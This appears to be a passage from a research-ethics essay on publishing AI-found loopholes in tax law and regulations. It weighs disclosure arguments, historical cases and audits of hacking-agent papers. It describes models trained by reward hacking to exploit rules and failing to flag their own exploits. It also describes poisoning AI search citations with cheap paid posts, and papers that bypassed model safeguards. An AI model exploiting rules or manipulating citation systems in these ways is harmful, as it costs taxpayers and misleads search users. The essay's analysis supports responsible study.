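A committee can treat a university post and a record of relevant research as fair evidence that a biologist means well. The same test works badly for tax, because many of the people who understand loopholes best are paid to help clients use them. Some people have also worked on both sides. One of Shelter Check's three creators had once briefly done legal research for the taxpayer in a case over PwC's scheme. Misuse is also harder to detect in tax, because a dishonest biologist still needs a laboratory, while a dishonest tax lawyer can memorise a strategy and advise clients on it, leaving little evidence that anyone broke a data use agreement.

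Vetting for loophole research should therefore look at an applicant's clients and sources of income more than at academic standing. It could require those who see an open loophole to give up paid tax planning in that area for some years. *Know Your Scientist* (Feldman, Feldman and Anton, 2026) proposes three levels of checks on users of biological AI tools, inspired by the rules against money laundering. *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, 2026) would make access depend on how risky a tool is, as the blog post *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026) explains. By the same logic, checks should be strict for a scheme that still works and minimal or absent for one that Congress has fully closed.

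Strict checks slow down urgent work. According to *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026), a proposed system for restricting biological data might have covered much of the early research on the virus. If promoters are already selling a tax scheme, a long review keeps the details from auditors while the scheme spreads.

If researchers share the withheld material only with people they know, the big advisory firms lose little, because they can pay to search for loopholes themselves. Those left out would include state tax departments, smaller countries whose laws contain similar provisions, consumer groups and journalists. Commey notes that giving a few people early access can replace wider release only if they cover much the same areas as everyone exposed to the threat. IRS researchers cover federal tax well, but they are not responsible for a state that copied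 the same wording. The insiders also gain publications and expertise they could later sell, and outsiders who doubt their findings cannot check them.

An independent body could reduce this favouritism by publishing its criteria, reporting how many applicants it refuses, and reserving places for people without connections. Small teams cannot easily set one up, since few have a sponsor like Microsoft to pay for it. For American tax law, Congress's Joint Committee on Taxation might serve as this body. Its non-partisan staff already handle confidential tax information and help to draft tax bills, so they could also start work on closing the loophole.

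## Is careful study more responsible than leaving the question alone?

At the end of their ethics statement, Liu and colleagues argue that reward hacking already happens, and that choosing not to study its social form would leave the weakness to "less-cautious actors" while defenders lacked the vocabulary to recognise it. They call a controlled study, run in a sandbox and reported at the level of mechanisms, the most responsible path they can identify.

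The argument has four premises:

1. Ordinary training already leads models to exploit rules.
2. Less careful people could discover this, and the loopholes, without the study.
3. Defenders need the knowledge in order to respond.
4. A controlled study adds little to what attackers can do.

These premises are in tension. If anyone can find the loopholes, withholding the strategies achieves little. And if attackers find them so easily, defenders should too, since they can use the same models. Defenders probably don't because few governments pay anyone to search laws already in force, while clients pay tax advisers well to find gaps. SocioHack did not test this explanation.

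### What ordinary training does

Liu and colleagues trained five open-weight models from two families, and each found between 46% and 61% of the historical patches, so the behaviour is not specific to one model. But SocioHack's training is unusual in two ways. The historical regulations all had known loopholes, so the results cannot show how often a model trained on a typical regulation would exploit it. The training also banned each strategy once it succeeded. A company training a model to reduce its clients' tax bills would have no reason to do that.

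The untrained model found nearly as many of the historical patches as the trained one, which further complicates the first premise. This weakens Liu and colleagues' claim that reward optimisation produces the behaviour, but it strengthens their case for studying it, because the danger then doesn't depend on anyone repeating their experiment.

### The lock-pickers of 1851

The defence that attackers already know the weaknesses is much older than AI. In 1851 Alfred Charles Hobbs came to the Great Exhibition in London representing the American lockmakers Day & Newell, and announced that he could pick any English lock. On 22 July, in front of 11 witnesses, he opened a Chubb "detector" lock on a strong-room door in 25 minutes and locked it again in seven. He then spent 51 hours over 16 days opening a padlock that the firm Bramah had displayed in its shop window for decades, with an offer of 200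 guineas to anyone who could pick it. In both cases he put pressure on the mechanism, felt which moving part resisted, eased it into place and went on to the next.

In *Rudimentary Treatise on the Construction of Locks* (1853), Hobbs and Dodd defended the public discussion of lock-picking against people who thought it wrong. They wrote that rogues are "very keen in their profession" and know more about it than any book could teach them. They compared the dispute with a recent scare over adulterated milk, when the exposure taught customers to be careful and told dealers nothing new. Honest people suffer most from ignorance of a weakness, they argued, because dishonest people will be the first to use it.

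The treatise's history of the Bramah lock gives this argument mixed support. At least 20 years earlier, a man had advertised in the newspapers that he would pick Bramah locks for people who had lost their keys. Within days or weeks, one of Bramah's employees had added false notches to mislead anyone trying to pick the lock. So an outsider already knew the method, and publicity led to a quick improvement. But a lecturer named Ainger then explained the method in the *Encyclopædia Britannica*, and according to the treatise, people had paid it very little attention since. If locksmiths had neglected a published method, many burglars may have neglected it too. Hobbs's demonstrations could have sent them looking for it, which is the attention hazard that Bostrom describes.

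The demonstrations also drew lockmakers' attention. After an engineer described the method at a meeting in June 1851, Chubb added teeth and notches that jammed the lock when someone put steady pressure on the bolt. The treatise's publisher invited Chubb and Bramah to describe their improvements and printed their answers in full.

These improvements helped people who bought a new, expensive lock. Churchill (2015), in *The spectacle of security*, notes that an older and much weaker type of lock remained widespread throughout the century because it was cheap. He concludes that the lock-picking contests were largely marketing and improved products less than many firms and observers had hoped. Hobbs's employer had a rival lock to sell, and Hobbs corrected the proofs of the book that defended him. The defence may still be right, but people who say that publication is harmless often gain from publishing.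 Academics also gain, because they need publications for their careers.

### The $14 test

*From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations* (Liu, Hong and colleagues, 2026), by a different team from SocioHack's, uses the same defence with better evidence. The team examined ten services, including ChatGPT and Perplexity, that answer questions by searching the web and citing pages. Each service cites some websites far more than others, and many of the heavily cited ones let almost anyone post. The team invented a technical concept and published articles about it on such sites. Eight of the ten services cited the articles within a week.

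The team then paid a marketing firm $14 to promote an invented research topic. In 28 minutes the firm published 13 posts on five websites, and an hour later the Chinese service Doubao was citing one of them. Liu, Hong and colleagues give three reasons for publishing their findings. Firms already sell the method. The measurements help defenders decide what to fix first, and help manipulators less, since manipulators can buy the know-how. And without the measurements, researchers and policymakers could not judge how serious the problem is. The team withholds the templates it used to write the posts. It warned all ten services, and six acknowledged the warning.

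The purchase is direct evidence that people outside research already use the method, though it was only one purchase and worked on one service. It does not show that sellers knew everything the team measured. The paper names the websites that each service prefers and reports that one article on a preferred site can achieve more than 20 elsewhere. That would help a manipulator, perhaps more than a template, which any chatbot could write. The experiment also affected real services. Doubao was still citing some of the invented material four days after the team deleted it.

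SocioHack offers no evidence comparable to the $14 purchase. The researchers could have asked tax advisers whether they already use AI to search for loopholes, or checked what legal software companies advertise. Without such evidence, the premise that less careful people would find the loopholes anyway rests mainly on the low cost of repeating the experiment.

### How much the study adds

The low cost also supports the premise that the study adds little to what attackers can do. But Liu and colleagues did give attackers proof that the approach works, along with prompts and settings that would have taken time to develop.

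SocioHack does not measure how much its paper and code help people find loopholes, although a small trial could. Researchers could take a tax rule that a legislature has fully repealed and ask two groups of law students to find loopholes in it. Both groups would have a chatbot, and one would also have the SocioHack paper and code. Tax lawyers would then rate the strategies without knowing which group produced them. Similar ratings for the two groups would support the premise that the paper and code add little to what a chatbot already offers.

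### When publication helps defenders

Publishing a method that attackers already know can still be harmful if it brings in new attackers and defenders can do nothing with the information. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, set out the conditions that determine which side gains more. Attackers gain little if they already have the knowledge, could easily discover it or cannot use it. Defenders gain a lot if they lack the knowledge, can use it, and can find a fix that works and reaches everyone without too great a burden. The people who gain most are in what Shevlane and Dafoe call a "Goldilocks zone", where they are skilled enough to apply the knowledge but not to discover it.

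Software flaws often meet the conditions for publication because patches are quick to write and spread, but flaws in physical and social arrangements meet them less often. In 2003 the computer scientist Matt Blaze showed how to work out a building's master key from the key to a single door. Locksmiths called him irresponsible, and he admitted that the only complete remedy was to stop using master keys. Criminals have used AI to imitate a chief executive's voice by phone. People can hardly stop recognising one another by voice, so a warning helps them only a little. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that, in a significant fraction of cases, publishing AI research will help misuse more than protection. They deliberately leave out other benefits of openness, such as public scrutiny of laboratories, so their conclusion does not settle whether to publish.

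They also show that AI researchers borrowed the case for openness from computer security, often without checking that the same conditions held. In 2019 a team at the University of Washington built Grover, a model that writes fake news, and released its code. The team argued that malicious people could easily build their own and that defenders needed to understand the attack. SocioHack closes with almost the same argument.

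Grover also shows how a defence can help an attacker. Its makers built a detector for its articles, and when they removed every article the detector recognised, the rest were harder to detect. An adviser could do the same with published loophole-finding software, discarding every scheme that the tax authority's copy would catch.

Some of SocioHack's results are useful to defenders because they show which remedies may not work. When Liu and colleagues multiplied the penalties in the scoring guides by up to 20, the model took longer to find its first loophole but still found most of the historical ones. If the same is true outside the simulation, a government that answers avoidance with higher fines will mostly delay it. When the researchers asked the model to judge its own strategies, it flagged only 37% of the loopholes as exploitative, so developers should not rely on a model to catch its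 own exploits. They also tried four changes to the training method on three of the regulations. The best reduced the share of patches found from 70% to 57%, a drop of about four patches out of 30.

Defenders can use these findings without seeing any strategies. Liu and colleagues also suggest that regulators could use the same method to test bills before they become law, but the researchers have tried this only on old rules whose loopholes were already known.

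The table applies Shevlane and Dafoe's conditions to a tax rule with an open loophole, an AI search service's policy on which websites to cite, and the citizenship clause in the Australian constitution.

| Condition | Tax rule | Search service's policy | Constitutional clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| What attackers already have | Large firms can probably find the scheme | Marketing firms sell the method | Official reports describe the flaw |
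| Who else could use a publication | Firms with clients but no research staff | Anyone who can open an account | Anyone who can search a citizenship register |
| Who could use it for defence | The tax authority and the legislature | The service's engineers | Parliament, parties and candidates |
| Whether a fix exists | Usually, by amending the rule | In part: the service can give new posts less weight, but may lose good sources | Only a referendum can change the clause, but candidates can usually renounce a foreign citizenship |
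| How a fix spreads | To all taxpayers at once | Service by service | Candidate by candidate |

For the tax rule, publication would mostly help medium-sized firms that could sell a scheme but would not have found it themselves. A single amendment would stop everyone from profiting, so researchers should tell the authorities first and publish after the rule is amended. The case for early publication is stronger for the search service, because the method is already on sale and the engineers can start work on a partial fix immediately.

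Candidates can protect themselves from the constitutional clause if they learn of the problem before they stand for election, even though changing the clause requires a referendum, which is slow and may fail. A researcher who found a similar flaw should therefore publish well before an election rather than after one. It is also debatable who would count as an attacker. The barrister who searched the New Zealand register was helping to enforce the constitution as written, and voters had an interest in knowing whether their representatives were eligible.

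### "Someone else will do it"

The premise about less careful people could mean that attackers would discover the loopholes themselves, or that another research team would soon publish the same work. Shevlane and Dafoe accept only the first as a reason to publish, because publication does less harm if attackers will have the knowledge anyway. They think researchers should ignore the possibility that another team will publish and ask instead what decision they would want the whole field to make.

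If a rival will certainly publish next week, holding back delays the harm by only a week, so it may seem odd to ignore the rival's plans. But the rival may be reasoning in the same way. Two teams that would both prefer silence can each publish because they expect the other to, and each will then seem to have predicted correctly.

Something like this happened with GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in stages during 2019 because it feared misuse. Two master's students at Brown University built and published their own version to show that withholding the model was futile. They showed that a small team could copy it, but their release also made the withholding less effective, so it is poor evidence that a copy would have appeared anyway.

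The excuse that someone else would do the work anyway also does little to reduce a researcher's responsibility. An adviser who sells an abusive tax shelter cannot defend himself by saying that another firm would have sold it. Researchers have a better defense because their work also has benefits, but those benefits have to justify the work. A rival's plans can reasonably affect the timing. A team that knows another group is about to publish an unrepaired loophole has good reason to warn the institution immediately, and perhaps to ask the other group to wait.

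### When any one group can publish

A group that decides carefully can still be wrong, and the risk grows with the number of groups. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, consider groups that all want to do good and can each take the same step alone. The most optimistic group decides for everyone. Suppose that publishing a certain loophole would do more harm than good, and that each of N groups has a probability p of wrongly judging it safe. The chance that at least one publishes is

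1 − (1 − p)^N.

With ten groups and a 10% chance of error each, this is 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65%. With 20 groups it is 88%.

The formula assumes that the groups' errors are independent, but researchers who read the same papers and use the same arguments tend to make the same mistakes. If all ten groups share a single judgement half the time and judge independently the other half, the chance of publication falls to about 38%. If they always shared one judgement, it would be 10%.

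Releasing the SocioHack environments means more groups could make this mistake, since everyone who runs them will get their own strategies.

Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", under which people in this position make themselves less likely to act alone. They can discuss the decision with the other groups, though this may mean sharing the dangerous information. A group can also assume that its own estimate is the most optimistic and require a larger expected benefit before acting. Voting is even more effective. If publication required six of the ten groups to agree, and their errors were independent, the chance of a wrong decision would fall from 65% to about 1 in 7,000.

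A group might also take other groups' silence as a warning. The blog post *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* considers groups that learn from one another's behaviour in this way, a possibility that Bostrom and colleagues' simplest model rules out. But a group can learn from the others' silence only if it knows that they had the same choice. A team that finds a new tax loophole usually cannot tell whether other teams are keeping quiet about it or have never seen it.

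The main objection is historical. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret American study of the Vietnam War, although most people with access to them presumably thought he should not. Bostrom and colleagues concede that the principle might have done harm in the past, and another post, *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, uses this concession against them. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember lone dissenters' successes better than their failures, and that earlier societies discouraged independent action so strongly that a little more of it was useful. They think acting alone is more dangerous now because modern science rewards being first.

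The same arithmetic applies to vetoes. If any one of ten reviewers could block a useful paper, and each had an independent 10% chance of wrongly thinking it dangerous, at least one would block it about 65% of the time. A majority vote protects against both mistakes, but the voters should not all come from the same profession, because a panel of tax advisers, for example, might vote to keep a profitable loophole secret.

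### The cost of silence

Tax advisers can keep exploiting a loophole that researchers leave alone. While they do so in secret, other taxpayers pay more or receive less without knowing why, and legislators cannot debate a gap that nobody has told them about. Some gaps may exist because a lobbyist asked for them, and voters can object only if they know. Researchers who keep quiet protect the public from new imitators, but they also help the people already exploiting the rule to continue.

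A simple comparison shows when publication is the cheaper course, counting only the money lost:

yearly loss after publication × years until repair < yearly loss in secret × years of secrecy.

Suppose a few advisers use a loophole that costs the treasury $10 million a year, and nobody else would notice it for 15 years. Silence would cost $150 million. If publication raises the loss to $50 million a year, the total is $100 million if the legislature closes the loophole in two years, but $200 million if it takes four. These figures are invented, but they show that whether publication is better than silence can depend on how quickly the loophole is closed. A private warning that led to a repair in two years without attracting imitators would limit the loss to $20 million.

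### Between open study and ignorance

In their closing argument, Liu and colleagues compare studying the problem with not studying it. This comparison leaves out several options, including a private warning. Researchers can study a loophole in confidence and show the results only to the people who can close it. They can publish after the loophole is fixed or on a set date, or wait for the affected institution to commission the work.

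A whole field can also pause its research. In 1974 American microbiologists agreed to stop experiments that combined DNA from different organisms until they had discussed the risks, and a conference at Asilomar in February 1975 agreed on guidelines. A pause on loophole research would work less well. Anyone can run the experiments on a rented computer, so a pause would restrain only the people careful enough to join it.

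Confidential work also has drawbacks. Outsiders cannot check it, and an institution that dislikes the findings can ignore them. A fixed publication date partly solves this, provided it leaves enough time to amend the law. Commissioned work should have the same condition, since a ministry that pays for a study may prefer to suppress it.

A tax authority that hires researchers to attack a rule should also insist on seeing each step, and should have the people who draft its amendments in the room. Bramah had invited the attack on its lock, given Hobbs a room on its premises for 30 days and accepted a panel of three arbitrators, but nobody watched him work. Afterwards the firm complained that it still did not know how to defeat its own lock, and offered another 200 guineas to anyone who would open one while it looked on.

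## Do researchers follow these practices, and who checks?

A sandbox or a private warning reduces harm only if researchers use it. The best evidence on whether they do comes from computer security. In *Recognition Without Mitigation*, Happe and Cito (2026) audited 54 papers on AI agents that attack computer systems. Nearly all the papers described safeguards for the experiment itself, but few described a specific step to stop other people misusing the agent.

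### An audit of 54 hacking agents

The papers were published between 2023 and 2026, and each presents a working program that uses a language model to choose and carry out attacks, such as breaking into a server. Security professionals carry out such attacks with the system owner's permission, a practice called penetration testing. Anyone who obtains one of these programs can also use it without the owner's permission.

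Happe and Cito searched Scopus, a database of published research, in June 2026 and found 35 of the papers among 215 results. They also screened 186 papers that cite either of two early studies, because many papers in this field appear only as preprints, and added 19. They kept papers whose main contribution was an attacking agent tested in an experiment, and left out benchmarks, chatbots that only give advice, and programs that only write exploits.

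Happe and Cito coded each paper on eleven points. They took ten from the 2026 rules of six security conferences and from the Menlo Report, a 2012 statement of ethics for computing research, and added one of their own about future models.

| Point | What the 54 papers reported |
|---|---|
| Ethics statement | 37% had a separate section, and 31% made scattered remarks |
| Who benefits | 56% named two or more groups, and the rest named one |
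| Harms and benefits | 44% mentioned both, but only 7% weighed them and stated a decision |
| Dual use | 57% recognised it |
| Future models | 17% considered them, and 4% said they could make misuse worse |
| Protecting the experiment | 91% described at least one measure, and 33% more than one |
| Ethics board | One paper mentioned a screening; nine others might have needed a review |
| New software flaws | One paper found some and told the makers |
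| Bypassed AI safeguards | Nine papers bypassed them, and none reported telling the model's developer |
| Release | 39% released code, 11% printed offensive prompts, 7% explicitly withheld or restricted code for security reasons, and 43% said nothing |
| Advice to defenders | 24% gave general advice, and 7% gave advice specific to AI attackers |

Eight papers, or 15%, reported what Happe and Cito call a concrete mitigation. This means reporting a flaw or a bypassed safeguard, restricting access for security reasons, or giving defenders advice specific to AI attackers. Seven of the eight were among the 31 papers that recognised dual use. Another 15 of those 31 reported no countermeasure, not even general advice such as keeping software up to date.

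The size of the gap depends on how one counts the many papers that neither released their code nor explained why, since some of those researchers may have withheld it for safety. On Happe and Cito's most generous count, which assumes that all of them did and includes general advice, 70% of the papers took some countermeasure. Either way, half of the papers released code or offensive prompts, and only four of those 27 reported a concrete mitigation.

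Happe coded all the papers and discussed difficult cases with Cito. Two language models then coded all the papers again from the same instructions, and the two researchers reviewed every disagreement. The coding still has weaknesses. The researchers do not report how often the coders agreed, and five of the 54 papers are their own. They also stress that they judged only what the papers report, so a team that took precautions without mentioning them would look careless.

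Peer review does not seem to have helped much. The preprints discussed ethics about one and a half times as often as the peer-reviewed papers, although the sample was too small to rule out chance. Most of the papers predate the 2026 conference rules, so this comparison is weak evidence of how well reviewers enforce them.

The audit gives no rate for research on laws and institutions. Its selection rules would have excluded SocioHack, which is a benchmark and attacks no computer. Some of the points fit law badly, since a tax code has no manufacturer to notify. A hacking agent can start work as soon as someone downloads it, while a person still has to carry out a legal strategy. The difference between protecting an experiment and protecting the public probably does apply to law, because in both fields a sandbox protects only the experiment.

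### Five papers on loopholes

The table compares what five papers on loopholes in laws and policies say about their own safeguards. The papers were chosen for their relevance, so they cannot show what is usual. "Not stated" means only that the paper does not mention that item.

| Paper | Type of target | Material released | Material withheld | Institution notified | Outside ethics review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
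| SocioHack (Liu and colleagues) | Older versions of real regulations, and invented ones | Environments, analysis code, prompts | Most strategies | Not stated | Not stated |
| Shelter Check (Blair-Stanek and colleagues) | US tax law | Code, five known strategies, one apparently new one | 31 known strategies | IRS researchers received the 36 known strategies; advance warning of the new one not stated | Not stated |
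| Legal Zero-Days (Sadler and Sherburn) | Altered copies of real statutes | Test code, a general description of one puzzle | The instructions given to the models | Not stated | Not stated |
| LegalSim (Badhe) | A simulated court | Prompts, sample rules, one sequence of exploiting moves | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| Policy-loophole audit (Cao) | The policies of an invented airline and shop | The full list of loopholes | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |

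SocioHack and Shelter Check would meet Happe and Cito's standard for a concrete mitigation, because they restrict material to prevent misuse. Badhe and Cao offer defenders advice instead. Badhe suggests, for example, that courts could make litigants pay more when they impose disproportionate burdens on their opponents, and add some randomness to scheduling. Cao recommends clearer policies.

Legal Zero-Days is the only one of the five papers without an ethics statement, but its design is one of the safer ones because the flaws it uses are planted. Sadler and Sherburn withheld the models' instructions to avoid contaminating future tests, not to prevent misuse.

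A statement can also be wrong. Liu and colleagues said that institutions had already patched the loopholes, but this is not true of hidden-city ticketing or the Texas two-step. Badhe promised not to give guidance specific to any jurisdiction, but one of the printed prompts suggests citing the section of the federal tax code that lets the IRS seize property. A reviewer could have found both discrepancies by comparing each statement with the rest of the paper and a few public sources. None of the five papers mentions a reviewer whose job was to do this.

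### Why an ethics board may never see the work

University research ethics boards mainly protect the people who take part in studies. Under American federal rules, a study has a human subject if the researcher gathers data about a living person through contact with them, or uses a living person's identifiable private information or samples. SocioHack has no such subjects. People checked some of its results, but the study was not about them.

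Even when American boards review a project, they are supposed to ignore the long-range effects of applying the knowledge gained. The rules give the example of "the possible effects of the research on public policy", which is very close to the harm that loophole research could cause. Other countries have different rules, and some have no such boards.

Boards can also miss people involved in a study. The University of Minnesota's board decided that the "hypocrite commits" study was not research on humans, although Linux developers spent time reviewing the deceptive changes. A leading security conference then accepted the paper. Hantke, Mrowczynski and colleagues interviewed 20 security researchers for *Reflection, Education, Consistency*. Several named this case as a reason conferences began checking ethics themselves. Interviewees also said that university boards often lack technical expertise.

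The Menlo Report, published by the US Department of Homeland Security, takes a wider view. It grew out of disputes over whether researchers could infiltrate botnets, which are networks of hijacked computers, and it sets out four principles:

- Respect for persons: researchers should seek consent and consider people whom the work affects indirectly.
- Beneficence: they should weigh likely harms against benefits and reduce the harms.
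- Justice: they should share the burdens and benefits of research fairly.
- Respect for law and public interest: they should obey the law, be open about their methods and results, and answer for what they do.

Under these principles, loophole researchers would also consider people whom a university board overlooks, such as the taxpayers who make up the revenue lost to an avoidance scheme. The principles do not settle the hardest choice, which is whether to publish a strategy, because openness about methods and results favours publishing it, while beneficence may favour keeping it quiet until the law changes. The people Hantke and colleagues interviewed found the report hard to apply, and the four leading security conferences did not mention it in their calls for papers until 2022.

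### What the conferences require

Security conferences now have the most detailed rules. The table shows what six of them asked for in 2026, according to Happe and Cito.

| Conference | Always required | Encouraged, or required in some cases |
|---|---|---|
| USENIX Security | Ethics section, analysis of who is affected, harms and benefits, mitigations | Dual use, ethics-board review, disclosure of flaws |
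| IEEE S&P | Ethics section | Harms and benefits, mitigations, ethics-board review, disclosure of flaws |
| NDSS | Harms and benefits | Ethics section, mitigations, ethics-board review, disclosure of flaws |
| IEEE EuroS&P | Harms and benefits | None of these |
| ACM CCS | None of these | All seven |
| ACM AsiaCCS | None of these | None of these |

All six can reject a paper for failing to address ethics, but none requires every paper to discuss misuse. USENIX Security, the strictest, required authors to describe their mitigations or list the risks they had left unmitigated, and to explain why they decided to go ahead. They also had to identify who might be affected, which security researchers call a stakeholder analysis. *A Guide to Stakeholder Analysis for Cybersecurity Researchers* (2025) explains how to include people affected indirectly, and USENIX's 2025 guidelines told authors to look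 beyond the most obvious group. ACM CCS referred its authors to the USENIX rules and warned that ethics board approval is neither strictly necessary nor always sufficient.

USENIX has since relaxed its main requirement, that every paper include an ethics section. It introduced this rule for its 2025 conference. Hantke and colleagues report that it rejected more than 20% of the papers in the first round, mostly because the section was missing. For 2027, USENIX only "strongly" encourages the section, though reviewers still assess the ethics of every paper and can reject one on those grounds.

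Three of the four leading conferences also have ethics committees. When a reviewer flags a paper, one or two committee members read it and question the authors, and the committee makes a recommendation to the chairs, who decide. The committee doesn't see papers that reviewers fail to flag, and one of Hantke and colleagues' interviewees had seen one conference accept a paper that another had rejected on ethical grounds. The committee also meets after the experiment is over, often when a preprint is already online. Some junior researchers wanted to consult a committee earlier, but senior ones said there was too little capacity and that a previous advice service had closed because few people used it.

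Conference rules on sharing can also make it harder for researchers to withhold material. SecArtifacts' *Ethics and open science policy* describes a USENIX policy under which papers face immediate rejection if their authors do not share their code and data. The 2027 call is more flexible. It lets authors withhold some material that attackers could use, and asks them to show it to reviewers in confidence if they can. This would suit loophole research well, since reviewers, with some help from lawyers, could check withheld strategies without publishing them.

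None of this applies to papers published elsewhere. Blair-Stanek and colleagues, for example, published their tests of tax strategies at AAAI, a general AI conference.

The AI conference NeurIPS and the ACL conferences on language technology rely more on checklists, though both can also send a paper to ethics reviewers. On the 2025 NeurIPS checklist, authors state whether their paper discusses harmful effects on society and whether they have safeguards for releasing data or models with a high risk of misuse. They may answer "no" if they explain why. The ACL checklist covers potential risks, licences and the intended use of released material, but has no separate question about safeguards for release. The NeurIPS question about safeguards is therefore closer to what loophole research needs, but neither checklist covers whether a target rule is still in force or whether anyone has warned the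 institution behind it.

### Review before the money arrives

Stanford University's Ethics and Society Review acts earlier than a conference can, and it considers harm to society as well as to participants. Applicants to certain grant programmes describe the risks their project poses to society and how they will reduce them. A panel of academics from several fields responds and may ask for changes, and the researchers receive the money only after completing the process. In a small survey that the review's founders published in 2021, 58% of researchers said the review had influenced their project's design.

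Before any training began for SocioHack, a panel of this kind could have asked for proof that all 32 historical regulations were fully patched. A conference committee can ask for the same proof, but only after the model has produced its strategies.

However, a funding review doesn't apply to people who don't need a grant, and training like SocioHack's is cheap enough for a student or a tax adviser to pay for personally. The review would mainly cover established university teams, who are also the most likely to have thought about the risks.

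### Do the rules produce empty statements?

Critics of compulsory ethics statements say researchers will write whatever satisfies the rule, and interviews by Hantke and colleagues provide some direct evidence of this. Two of the junior researchers said they copied text from other papers or had a language model write the statement. A senior researcher compared the rules to complicated password requirements, which lead people to reuse passwords or choose weak ones.

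But more than half of the 20 interviewees said that writing an ethics section helped them think about their work, and one said they had thought about ethics more for USENIX Security in 2025 than for any other conference. People who agree to an interview about ethics probably care about it more than most, so the interviews don't show how common these reactions are among researchers.

Happe and Cito's audit is weaker evidence for the objection than it first appears. It shows that many researchers who discuss misuse do little about it, but most of them wrote before the rules existed, so the rules cannot have caused the problem. However, Happe and Cito predict that the problem will continue, because authors can satisfy most of the rules by describing harms without preventing any.

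They suggest asking authors what they have done to prevent misuse, which harms remain, and how better models could change the answer. Such questions are harder to answer with copied text. For a paper on legal loopholes, a conference could ask for details that a reviewer could verify in an afternoon, such as when the authors last checked that each rule had been patched, and which official they told about any open gap and when.

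Ethics sections were compulsory for the 2026 USENIX conference and are optional for 2027. Someone could test the objection by coding the papers from both years on Happe and Cito's eleven points. If the rule made researchers write about ethics without changing what they did, the 2027 papers should contain fewer ethics sections but just as many concrete mitigations.
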